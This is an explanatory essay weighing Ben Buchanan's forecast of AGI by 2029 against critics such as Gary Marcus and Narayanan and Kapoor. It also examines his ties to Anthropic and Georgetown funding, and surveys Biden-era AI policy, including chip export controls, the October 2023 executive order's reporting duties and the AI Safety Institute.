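Forecasters disagreed about how much to trust such trend lines. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked the AI forecaster Ege Erdil why, after two years of such fast progress, it should take another thirty to automate all remote work. Erdil replied that many people look at the trend lines "and just extrapolate" to 2027 or 2030. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten argued that extrapolation has a good record, citing Moore's law and the spread of solar panels. The commenter suggested giving equal odds to progress being slower than the trend, on it or faster, which would make AGI about 66% likely within five to ten years, a longer period than Buchanan gave.

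The trends gave Buchanan good reason to think AGI might arrive by January 2029, but less reason to think it probably would, because that required the software trend to continue and AI to improve at a similar pace in other mental work.

### Marcus's four missing abilities

Gary Marcus would not have extrapolated from the trends. He gave AGI "almost zero chance" of arriving within two to three years, partly because he discounts what the industry says about itself and partly because he thinks current systems lack four abilities that any AGI would need. He had listed those abilities in his first book, *The Algebraic Mind*, in 2001.

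Marcus argued that an AGI should be able to learn an abstract rule and apply it to new cases, however little they resemble its training examples. It should also reason reliably with abstractions, keep track of particular people and things without making up facts about them, and understand complicated grammar and meaning. On the first ability, he cited a study in which OpenAI's o1-mini failed at multiplying very long numbers, such as a 20-digit number by a 19-digit one, though a good scientific calculator would have got every answer right. On the third, he pointed out that language models still made up facts and that objects sometimes behaved impossibly in videos from Sora, OpenAI's video generator.

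He wrote that nobody had found a principled solution to any of these problems in a quarter of a century. AGI by 2027 or 2028 would, he argued, require solving all of them almost at once, which reminded him of the Sidney Harris cartoon in which a step in the mathematics on a blackboard reads "then a miracle occurs". He did not think any of the problems was impossible, but he thought it far more likely that researchers would solve some in the next few years and others later.

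People are also bad at multiplying 20-digit numbers, an objection Marcus anticipated. He said that an AGI shouldn't make such errors, and that arithmetic is useful because it shows whether a system has learned a rule or is repeating things like those it has seen. Outsiders can't tell in most subjects, since the companies don't publish their training data. This is a good reason to study multiplication. But Marcus had accepted Buchanan's definition of AGI as reasonable, and that definition compares machines with humans, who forget things, contradict themselves and use calculators. A model that can run a calculator program can multiply the same way.

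Marcus also assumed that a weakness persists until someone finds a principled solution to it. But AI agents had begun to repeat their mistakes less often, although nobody had announced a solution to that problem. Kwa and colleagues reviewed 31 failed attempts by a version of GPT-4 from late 2023 and found that in 12 it had repeated an action that had already failed. In 32 failed attempts by o1, a newer OpenAI model, this happened only twice. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, against eight for GPT-4, though it was failing at harder tasks. Marcus conceded in a footnote that o1 also multiplied better than GPT-4o, an earlier model, but he suspected that OpenAI had trained o1 specially on mathematics, and he still considered it wildly unreliable.

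The disagreement is over whether errors that become rarer every year will become rare enough for ordinary work without a new idea. Marcus had evidence that errors were still common, and METR had evidence that they were becoming rarer. Neither kind of evidence could rule out AGI within four years or show that it was likely.

### GPT-4.5 and the two uses of computing power

Marcus's other main argument was that scaling had stopped working. Weeks before the interview, *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall* (Marcus, 2025) repeated his long-standing view that scaling laws were "merely empirical generalizations, rather than physical laws". *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025), a commentary for Fortune, estimated that around half a trillion dollars had been invested in scaling. Marcus thought GPT-4.5, released on 27 February, proved him right. *Hot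 take* noted that the model still made things up, that it barely beat Anthropic's latest model on some measures, and that one respected forecaster had found it so underwhelming that he moved his date for AGI further away. Fortune (2025) also reported that it was not a clear leap across the board.

Marcus accused Klein of leaving out evidence such as press reports that Orion, the project meant to produce GPT-5, was late and disappointing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the investor Marc Andreessen had also made remarks that seemed to concede diminishing returns. Grok 3 had disappointed people despite its size. Some reviewers of Deep Research, the tool that had impressed Klein, found its output full of invented facts. One tester told Marcus that it failed miserably whenever he tried it on something he could verify, and its admirers granted that it showed no originality. Academic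 researchers had found that GPT models that did well on analogy puzzles did worse when the puzzles were changed slightly.

Marcus was right that listeners should have heard this. He mentions Nadella's admission that AI had so far had minimal effect on GDP, but that has as little bearing on what AI can do as low unemployment does. The industry's long record of broken promises, such as driverless cars everywhere, is a better reason for doubt. The reviews of Deep Research are directly relevant to Klein's high opinion of it. In Read's essay, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warns that people are "wowed" by the report format and underestimate how hard it is to check a ten-page paper.

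In *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern identifies a weakness in the argument from GPT-4.5. Returns to scale have always diminished. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in computing power brings a smaller improvement than the one before, so the scaling laws would fail only if a model did worse than they predict. Marcus cited reviews, prices and test scores, none of which shows that GPT-4.5's loss was higher than the laws implied. But this defence does little to support Buchanan's forecast, because if a hugely expensive model can follow the scaling laws exactly and still strike many users as a minor improvement, the laws are a poor guide to when AGI will arrive.

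A stronger reply is that developers had another way to use computing power. OpenAI made GPT-4.5 by using more of it to train the model to predict text. Since September 2024 the company had also been selling reasoning models, which use more computing power on each answer. A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and can notice mistakes before it replies. Fortune explained that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could decide whether a question needed this kind of reasoning, and that GPT-4.5 couldn't reason this way at all. *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* described a growing divide among researchers over whether to scale up training or reasoning, and noted that GPT-4.5 had lagged behind Deep Research, which uses a reasoning model.

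Marcus could therefore be right about what he called "pure scaling" and still be wrong about AGI. The forecast depended on the overall ability of the best systems, and companies had just found a new way to raise it. The time-horizon study supports this reading. In a later version of their paper, Kwa and colleagues added o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025, and measured its horizon at about 110 minutes. That was above the long-run trend, and it would have been below if progress had stalled.

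Reasoning models are expensive to run because a company pays for long chains of thought every time a customer asks something, whereas it pays for training only once. They are also easiest to train on problems with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics and code, and many jobs have few of those. The model that failed at long multiplication in the study Marcus cited was a reasoning model. So he had grounds to doubt that this method would lead to AGI. But the method was only six months old, and to put the chance at almost zero he had to be nearly certain how far it would go.

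### How fast people would use it

A month after the interview, Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor raised a different doubt in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compared AI to electricity and expected it to change the economy profoundly, but over decades. They distinguished inventing new AI methods from developing useful products, and both from adoption, when people change how they work. They argued that different factors limit the speed of each stage, and that a breakthrough in methods does little to speed up the other two.

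Electricity is Narayanan and Kapoor's main example. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power made little visible difference to productivity. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned the whole building around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. They also thought that people were adopting AI more slowly than headlines suggested. In August 2024, some 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but so lightly that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

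They expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect an infection, so its predictions in testing partly reflected what doctors already suspected.

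None of this directly contradicts Buchanan's forecast, which wasn't about adoption. In a follow-up that September, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the two men stressed that their view does not require AI's capabilities to stop improving. They found it strange that people had become more receptive to their essay after a disappointing release from OpenAI. They also predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections, but Buchanan's forecast only requires AI to match them.

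Other parts of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay do affect the forecast. They argue that the easier a task is to test, the less it tends to resemble professional work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but this revealed very little about whether it could practise law, because the exam rewards memory and much of a lawyer's work calls for judgement. METR's tasks, which a computer can mark, are open to the same objection. Narayanan and Kapoor add that much of the knowledge in an organisation is never written down, so an AI cannot learn it by training on text. Waymo and its rivals needed some two decades of driving on real roads to develop self-driving cars, while the program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself.

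Kwa and colleagues at METR had a possible answer to the problem of unwritten knowledge, which new employees also lack and learn on the job. They chose a month as their milestone partly because that is about when a new hire starts to become useful, and they thought an AI system able to work for that long might learn about a company in the same way. Adopting such a system would then be different from adopting the electric motor. Factories had to be rebuilt to benefit from motors, but firms already know how to take on new employees, and a system that met Buchanan's definition could help with any reorganising that was still needed. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that it still couldn't speed up regulators, drug trials or hospital lawyers. That seems right for medicine but less so for software or advertising.

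Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis because, they say, it involves secret capabilities and needs separate study, so their timetable doesn't cover the uses that concerned Buchanan most. He agreed with them that adoption is hard and used the same comparison, telling ChinaTalk that agencies would have to redesign their work as factories once did for engines and electricity. But he treated the problem as more urgent, saying that Britain and France invented the tank during the First World War and never quite worked out how to use it, and that twenty years later the Germans used it to roll across Europe.

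## Whether officials were repeating the AI companies' claims

Much of the evidence behind Buchanan's forecast, including the scaling-laws paper and GPT-3, came from AI companies. The engineers officials consulted about the pace of progress also worked for firms that stood to gain if investors thought AGI was near. Sceptics suspected that officials believed AGI was coming only because the companies had told them so.

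### Who gains from the forecast

Marcus noticed that Klein said little about his own reasons for believing AGI was close. Apart from one good experience with Deep Research, Klein relied on people in industry and government who kept telling him so. Marcus distrusted such reports because of the industry's "vested interest" in the belief ("how else to justify the lavish valuations"). If he is right that companies have fooled officials, an official's agreement with a company is no further evidence that AGI is close, because the official got the idea from the company. Marcus also thought that Britain and the United States had set up research centres largely because of the belief, and that chip controls and huge building projects depended on it almost entirely.

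Read was more concerned with journalists. He told CJR that people who imply the economy is about to be transformed are helping AI companies to raise money. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft let OpenAI end the partnership once its board declared that it had achieved AGI, so Read thought anyone who treated AGI as real was doing Sam Altman a big favour. He accepted that Klein and Roose were accurately describing how people in the industry talk, but he thought reporters should keep some distance from that talk, and that those who announce AGI is coming "become part of the industry". He wanted a prominent believer to explain why similar promises about cryptocurrency had come to nothing.

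The usual reply is that insiders know more. Read quotes Casey Newton, who argued that outside critics focus on what AI does worst today while the people building it improve what it does best every day. Read answered that insiders have a poor record of predicting dates. This is a good reason to discount them, but he doesn't list their failed forecasts. He does quote a prediction that AI would "nuke" the bottom third of performers in computer jobs within 24 months, but as an example of the self-promoters who filled Twitter in 2023. The criticism also fits Buchanan poorly, since his main prediction from 2020, that computing power would be central to AI, had held up well, though that was easier to forecast than AGI by 2029.

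The AI Now Institute objected on political grounds, calling AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" because people use it to justify almost any damage, including to the climate. It thought this let governments "sit on their hands" about present harms. It also described the US government as the companies' "chief enabler" through investment, executive power and a refusal to regulate. In its view, nurses who want a say in how hospitals use AI and parents who object to facial recognition in classrooms lose influence to engineers. It thought warnings of catastrophe had much the same effect as promises, because they also make AI seem all-powerful and encourage an arms race with China.

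Its historical example is the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s. The Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on ambitious AI research, partly for military reasons and partly because it feared Japan would get ahead, and the programme failed to meet its goals. This case slightly complicates Marcus's account, because officials who fear a foreign rival may be quick to believe in powerful AI without a company fooling them. Officials who specialise in AI may also have their own reason to believe in it, since they become more important if AI is about to change everything.

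Bad hospital software would hurt patients even if AGI were two years away, so the institute's complaint about neglected harms doesn't show whether Buchanan's forecast was right. His belief in AGI had not made him indifferent to such harms. Marcus praised him for warning Klein that unchecked use of AI could encroach on people's rights.

### Buchanan and Anthropic

Klein answered the charge of hype by saying that no big lab was paying Buchanan. Less than three months later, on 30 May 2025, Albergotti reported that Buchanan was advising Anthropic and had been working for the company "on safety and other issues". His article was mainly about the White House's anger at Anthropic, which was lobbying against a plan to stop states from regulating AI. Trump's staff complained that the company had hired former Biden officials, including Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra, who had belonged to Buchanan's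 small group of believers in computing power. Anthropic also employed policy staff who had worked for Republicans.

Buchanan has disclosed his ties to AI companies himself. When he brought up an Anthropic paper on Chinese hackers in a late 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he added that he did "some advising for Anthropic and other cyber and AI companies" but had had nothing to do with the paper. Buchanan and Collins (2025), in *The AI Grand Bargain*, an essay for Foreign Affairs, put a similar disclosure right after Anthropic's estimate that the United States would need 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses. Readers needed the disclosure there because the essay urges the government to help AI companies get electricity, foreign experts and protection from spies, and the electricity figure comes from a company that would benefit. Buchanan and Collins do say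 that companies, not citizens, should pay for the new power.

It is unclear from these accounts whether Buchanan was already advising Anthropic when he spoke to Klein. He left the White House on 20 January 2025, the interview appeared on 4 March, and Albergotti's report shows only that the work had started by 30 May. Buchanan's own disclosures don't include a starting date, and his biography at the Knight First Amendment Institute doesn't mention the advising. It is also unclear whether Anthropic paid him, or how much. Klein's assurance to his listeners was false if Buchanan had a paid role by early March, and accurate but soon outdated if the role came later.

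Anthropic can't have given Buchanan his basic view of AI, because he published it in the summer of 2020, before the company existed. Anthropic probably wanted an adviser who knew Washington and already agreed with it on many things. But advising a company can still make a person slower to change his mind. When Buchanan said in late 2025 that he saw no sign of AI progress slowing down, his claim bore on the prospects of a company he advised.

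In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced an advisory council of eleven former senators and senior officials, including the Republican Roy Blunt. Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors* lists among the members Buchanan's former colleague David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA. Cohen was one of the intelligence leaders whom Buchanan praised for understanding how much AI would change their work. This doesn't show that Anthropic influenced these officials while they were in government, but what they have said about AI since then comes from people with a tie to the company.

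### The Georgetown money

In April 2026, the Washington Examiner published documents, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, about Buchanan's move from Georgetown to the White House. His employer at Georgetown, CSET, received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of CSET's funding. Open Philanthropy got most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021, at about the time Buchanan entered government.

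Senator Ted Cruz had already objected to such arrangements in 2024. He wrote to federal agencies that experts on loan to the government might be shaping AI policy for the benefit of "their organizations' funders and not the American people", and he named Moskovitz. Buchanan told the newspaper that Congress had created the hiring law to bring in technical academics, and that Trump had also used it to hire AI experts. The newspaper cautioned that ties to CSET don't prove that its donors dictated anyone's opinions, since donors often support people who already agree with them. Some critics say such support still gives the wishes of the rich more weight in policy debates.

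The caveat is right. Payment records show that taxpayers paid for Buchanan's work in the White House through monthly reimbursements to Georgetown. A profit motive is also unlikely, because Open Philanthropy began funding CSET in 2019, before Anthropic existed. Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic grew to a reported $500 million, but he transferred it to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

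The critics' point about the influence of donors is stronger. An official looking for AI experts in 2021 could find a centre of them at Georgetown because one foundation had paid for it. If another donor had spent $97 million on scholars who thought as Marcus does, the White House might have hired some of them instead. The government can end up hearing one side more often without anyone being corrupt or insincere.

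The newspaper also seems to have confused two policies. It reported that Trump had rescinded the chip restrictions that Buchanan helped to create, and quoted Semafor's description of him as one of their key architects. But Albergotti was describing the "diffusion rule", a measure from late in Biden's presidency that also limited chip sales to countries other than China, including the Gulf states. The controls on China date from October 2022. Anthropic does support such policies, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists chip controls among the measures it has argued for. But the letter the newspaper cites, in which Anthropic asked the Trump administration to keep the controls, came more than two years after Buchanan and his colleagues had won the argument over China.

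### The criticism from the right

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, made the most hostile version of the charge while he was Trump's AI adviser. In *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, Pietsch (2025) reports that Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or getting the government to write rules that suit it. A large company can afford lawyers and safety tests that would ruin a start-up, so it may welcome strict rules and frighten people into asking for them. The next month, Sacks argued that the public's distrust of AI was manufactured. Fortune (2025) reported that he relied on work by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture, who traced much of the money behind hundreds of pro-regulation groups to a few donors, including Moskovitz.

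In March 2026 Sacks extended the charge to Buchanan's colleagues, writing in a post on X that Biden's AI staff had gone straight from the administration to jobs at Anthropic. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group, reported that the post had drawn nearly 60 million views. Sacks was responding to a 2024 clip in which the investor Marc Andreessen described meetings with Biden's officials. Andreessen said they told him that two or three big companies would control AI, and that the government would protect those companies from competition and tell them what to do. Two days before the post, Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, after a dispute about military uses of its AI.

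Sacks and Marcus both thought the companies were exaggerating. Marcus thought they were making promises to attract investors, while Sacks thought Anthropic was trying to alarm regulators, though a company could do both. By June 2026, Sacks had left his post for the president's science and technology council (Axios, *Inside the White House's AI power center*, 2026), and he was still blaming AI chief executives for hyping the risks without explaining the benefits (Fortune, 2026). In July, Crilly's *Security expert* (2026) reported the view that Anthropic's dire warnings about its own AI were "pure hype".

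But in 2025, when most heads of technology companies were trying to please the new administration, Amodei annoyed it by predicting that AI would wipe out half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, Albergotti reported. A chief executive who cared only about money could have said something more reassuring. This is some reason to think that Amodei meant it, though he could be sincere and wrong.

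Two explanations fit the hiring that Sacks described. Biden's officials may have favoured Anthropic in the hope of jobs, or Anthropic may have hired people who already shared its views. Buchanan's 2020 writing supports the second explanation in his case. The chip controls also count against the idea that officials simply did what the industry wanted. They reduced sales in China for Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and Buchanan told ChinaTalk that Nvidia was foremost among the big companies that were unhappy about them. He acknowledged that corporate lobbying can damage national security, and said his colleagues had resisted it "a fair amount". However, the controls are a weaker answer to Sacks than to Marcus, because Anthropic buys chips rather than selling them, so a ban on sales to China costs it little and holds back its Chinese competitors.

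The critics have interests too, so ignoring interested parties would leave hardly anyone to consult. KQED's *How Trump's AI Czar Is Benefiting From Policies He Sets* describes a New York Times investigation that found Sacks had helped shape AI and cryptocurrency policies that benefited him and his friends. Andreessen invests in start-ups. Even Marcus has long promoted neurosymbolic AI, which rivals the big labs' approach and would probably attract more money if people lost faith in language models.

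### What officials could check for themselves

A better question is how much officials could find out without taking a company's word for it. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that his advice to students who want to influence technology policy is to "get closer to the tech". With AI, that usually means getting closer to the companies, because they build the most advanced systems. He described lobbying as pressure that officials can resist. Marcus worried about officials depending on the companies for their basic picture of the facts, which is harder to resist.

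The research that convinced Buchanan before 2021 did come from a lab. He credited the scaling-laws paper to Amodei "and the team that later founded Anthropic", the company Buchanan now advises. But the paper is much better evidence than a rumour, because it contains measurements and a formula that other researchers could test by training their own models and seeing whether the error fell as predicted. Marcus cited research from Apple, which also has a stake in how people see AI, for his own technical case, and that was reasonable for the same reason.

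Nobody could check the date of AGI, because the paper doesn't give one. To get from the formula to AGI by January 2029, Buchanan had to judge how much better the models would become at real work. He may have reached that judgement independently, but the people with the most relevant experience worked at the labs, and only they had used the newest models for months.

Secret intelligence could have helped officials check whether recent AI progress was real. Spies might learn how many chips a Chinese company had, how much it was spending or how good its unreleased models were. If Chinese engineers were seeing the same steady progress as American ones, officials would have had a reason to believe in it that didn't depend on American companies' claims. By January 2025 the public had some evidence of this kind, since DeepSeek had come close to the best American models and had no stake in American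 share prices. This evidence showed that recent progress was real, but not what future models would be able to do in 2028.

Buchanan and Collins call AI a technology "that government is not inventing and about which it knows worryingly little". They were writing in late 2025, after many of the experts hired under Biden had left or been fired, so the government may have known more a year earlier. Even so, the description is surprising, because Buchanan's own interview ran under a headline about what the government knows.

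Government testing came closest to independent evidence. The AI Safety Institute could examine some models before their release, and its staff could choose their own tests instead of accepting the company's scores. By giving the same tests to successive models, they could eventually have measured the pace of progress themselves. But the institute was new, and a few results from 2024 would have covered only a short period. It also depended on the companies for access to the models.

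In 2023 Buchanan pushed for another useful test, the AI Cyber Challenge. It was a new version of a 2016 contest, run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, in which machines played a hacking game called capture the flag. He told ChinaTalk that the 2016 machines could "kind of" play one another but were nowhere near the best humans, and he wanted to find out what machine learning had changed. The new contest let the government compare two generations of technology in a competition it had organised itself. But DARPA ran it in 2024 and 2025, so Buchanan could have had only part of the result when he left office, and a contest in finding and fixing software flaws is weak evidence of how well AI can do accountancy or teaching.

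Officials therefore had good evidence, some of it from outside the labs, that AI was improving fast, but much less independent evidence that it would reach AGI by 2029. Buchanan seems to have kept relying on the companies' own evidence since then. In late 2025, to argue that progress was speeding up, he cited a Google paper about AlphaEvolve, a Google system that he credited with finding a 23% better way to do one of the basic calculations in AI training.

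### How many witnesses Klein had

A claim can be true even when a company profits from people believing it. Many drugs work as their makers say, but doctors still ask for a trial because the makers would praise the drugs either way. If AI companies would say that AGI was near whether or not it was, their saying so is no evidence, and a listener should rely on the rest of the evidence. The hype objection can remove a reason for expecting AGI soon, but Marcus needed his separate technical case to argue that it would come late.

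Klein seems to have been impressed by how many people told him the same thing, but their agreement is much weaker evidence if they share a source. Suppose ten neighbours tell you that the water will be off tomorrow. You can be nearly certain if each of them phoned the water company, but if they all read the same note on a lamp post, that note is your only evidence, and it could be a prank.

Agreement among several people can be much stronger evidence if they reached their views independently. Suppose you start by giving AGI by 2029 a one-in-ten chance, or odds of 1 to 9, and an informed person is twice as likely to tell you it is coming if it is than if it isn't. One such person doubles the odds to 2 to 9, or about 18%. Ten people who had each worked it out from separate evidence would double the odds ten times, to 1,024 to 9, or about 99%. If all ten were repeating one person, your estimate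 should still be about 18%.

Klein's callers were only partly independent of one another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete, and employees at each can see unreleased models that the others can't, so he probably heard from people with separate evidence. But these employees read the same papers and often move between companies, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. The researchers who called him were following the companies' work, and the officials had been talking to the companies. People who don't expect AGI soon also have little reason to call a columnist to say so.

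The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, asked nearly 500 AI researchers whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, in a survey cited by the AI Now Institute. Some 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely. Klein's audience should have heard this figure, which shows that the agreement among his callers did not extend to the field. It doesn't refute Buchanan, though, because the question was about current approaches and set no deadline. A researcher could have agreed with the majority and still expected a new method to produce AGI by 2029. The researchers also read one another's papers, so their opinions aren't fully independent.

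Buchanan did more than repeat the companies' claims. He had studied the subject for years, and somebody who checks an argument carefully can find mistakes in it. But if the underlying evidence is wrong, even an expert's review won't fix it, and somebody has to collect new evidence. METR did something like that when it timed professionals at work and ran the AI models on the same tasks itself, but it published the results fifteen days after Klein's interview.

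## What the Biden administration did about AI

Biden's officials did not all have the same forecast for AI, but they produced many AI policies between October 2022 and January 2025. The toughest limited what China could buy. The administration asked much less of American labs. They promised to test their models, and for a little over a year those training the very largest models had to report the results. The government also hired experts, set up a small testing body and studied which workers AI might displace.

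### Chips for China

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department barred companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips, or the tools to make them, without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export office, announced the rule in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), which describes the target as "certain high-end chips used in military applications".

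The rule applied to foreign factories as well as American ones. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls* (2022) lists new "foreign direct product" rules, which cover goods made abroad with American technology. A Taiwanese factory that used American machines therefore couldn't sell the restricted chips to China either. The rule also required American citizens to get a licence before helping a Chinese plant make advanced chips.

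The first version of the export controls restricted a chip only if it was both very fast and able to exchange data with other chips very quickly. Nvidia slowed down the connections and legally kept selling chips to China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800s to train the base model for its January 2025 release.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the connection speed test from its export controls on AI chips and added one based on performance density, a chip's computing power divided by its area. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that if he could do it again, he would have used that measure in 2022 and moved sooner on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip. The department did not restrict that memory until December 2024.

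The export controls had a bigger gap for chip-making machines. The administration could have used the foreign-product rule to ban nearly all sales of these machines to China, but it chose to negotiate with the Dutch and the Japanese, whose companies make many of them. Schneider, the ChinaTalk host, said that exports of the machines to China had doubled after the controls began, and that officials might list one Chinese factory but not the one across the street. Buchanan conceded that the bureau enforcing the rules was "chronically underfunded".

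As buyers of chips, the American labs lost almost nothing by all this.

Trump has kept the controls but loosened them. In April 2025 his administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with the rules. That summer it allowed the sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government got 25%. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

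### A worldwide rule, and a meeting in Geneva

A week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department extended the chip controls to most of the world. The new rule, usually called the diffusion rule, sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy nearly as many chips as they liked. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes still couldn't buy them. All other countries, including India, Poland and the Gulf states, could import only a limited number. The aims included stopping Chinese companies from getting chips through third countries and keeping the largest data centres in America and allied countries.

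This rule would have restricted American companies more than any other Biden administration measure. It required big American cloud companies that wanted general permission to build abroad to keep at least half of their AI computing power at home. It also required labs to get a licence before sending the weights of their most powerful closed models to most countries. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.) Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the requirements, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was scrapping the rule.

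American and Chinese officials also met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their governments' first formal talks on AI. Tarun Chhabra, one of Buchanan's small group, led the American side with Seth Center of the State Department. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no more talks of this kind under Biden.

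That November, Biden and President Xi Jinping did agree that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was sensible, but it did not require either country to change how it developed AI, and neither could check that the other was keeping it. The idea of regular talks came back in 2026. *The End of the AI Binary* (Frazier, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the two governments might discuss the risks of AI models in recurring talks.

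### What American labs had to do

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that seven American companies had agreed to a set of AI safety promises. Associated Press' *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules* (2023) reported that OpenAI had also agreed. The other two were Anthropic and Inflection, and more companies signed later. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), protect their model weights from theft, share information about risks and develop ways to mark AI-generated content.

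The promises required little of the companies. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), a law firm's summary, points out that many AI companies were already red-teaming their models. Promises about particular models covered only future models more powerful than GPT-4 and any other model already on sale. There was no penalty for breaking the promises. The companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues came into force, but Congress never passed any.

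Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 turned part of this into a legal duty. Its text, in the Federal Register (2023), relies on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War that lets a president direct industry for national defence. Any company training a large enough model, or showing that it intended to, had to tell the government about:

- its current and planned training, and how it was protecting the work from sophisticated attackers
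- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they were guarding them
- the results of its red-team tests, and what it had done about them

Until the government published its own testing guidance, the third item included any tests of whether the model could make it easier to build biological weapons, find and exploit flaws in software, influence real events, or copy itself and spread.

"Large enough" meant more than 10^26 calculations in training. This was roughly 300 times the number OpenAI used for GPT-3. For models trained mainly on biological data, such as gene sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Anyone who had a very large computing cluster also had to report where it was and how powerful it was. The order defined such a cluster as one able to do 10^20 calculations a second, and dividing the first threshold by this one shows how the two fit together:

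10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days

No cluster runs at its theoretical maximum for long, so in practice a training run of that size would take about a month on such a machine. The thresholds therefore applied to the few companies able to train the next generation of models, and to almost no one else working on AI.

Companies above the threshold had to report to the government but did not need its permission. A lab could report that its model had helped testers plan a biological attack, release the model the next day, and still have met its reporting duty. Reporting meant paperwork and some loss of secrecy, a small burden for a company that could afford a month on one of the biggest computers in the world.

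In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports routine, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Labs would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months and then answered follow-up questions, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). The department hadn't finished the rule when Biden left office.

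Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). Three days later he signed another, which told his advisers on science, AI and national security to review every policy and rule made under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025).

### Teaching the government about AI

Most of Biden's executive order assigned work to federal agencies. The Energy Department, for instance, had to develop tools for testing whether a model could help someone make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The tools had to be able to assess "near-term extrapolations" of what AI could already do, so the drafters were considering the next few models as well as the current ones. The department also had to set up a pilot programme aimed at training 500 new AI researchers by 2025. The Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security each had to try using AI to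 find and fix flaws in government software.

Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the administration hired "probably more than a thousand" people to do this work in 2023 and 2024, and that this hiring was a priority of his once he was working with the chief of staff's office.

Within this effort, the AI Safety Institute dealt most directly with the labs. The administration announced it in November 2023 and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a century-old Commerce Department agency that worked on subjects such as weights and measures. Congress gave the institute up to $10 million in its first budget, less than a tenth of what Sam Altman said GPT-4 had cost to train. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, had a small staff and no power to demand access to a model or delay its release. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the institute early access to their models, which took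 some staff time.

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from its name, but the institute kept the job of testing models. Frazier wrote in May 2026 that several leading labs had agreed to let the center test their models, and that it would need far more money and talent to do this well.

The National Security Memorandum of October 2024 also came from the executive order, which gave officials 270 days to send the president a draft. It bound agencies, not companies. It required spy agencies and the military to adopt advanced AI faster, under rules that included keeping a human involved in any decision to use nuclear weapons. It also made the AI Safety Institute the government's main point of contact for labs willing to have their models tested. The memorandum cost the labs nothing and was likely to bring them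 customers. Trump's first orders put it under review without repealing it.

Six days before leaving office, Biden also signed an order to lease federal land to companies for AI data centres. Trump replaced it with his own order in July 2025.

### Preparing for lost jobs

If Biden's officials had expected machines to do almost any mental task by 2029, one might expect to find plans to help the people whose jobs those machines could do. The executive order's "Supporting Workers" section called for two reports, one from the president's economists on AI and the labour market, and one from the Labor Department on whether existing programmes, such as unemployment insurance, could cope with people who lost their jobs to AI. The second report also had to suggest new help, including new laws. The department also had to write voluntary good practices for employers. The closest thing to a firm rule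 was guidance on the existing legal duty of companies that use AI to monitor their staff to pay them for every hour worked.

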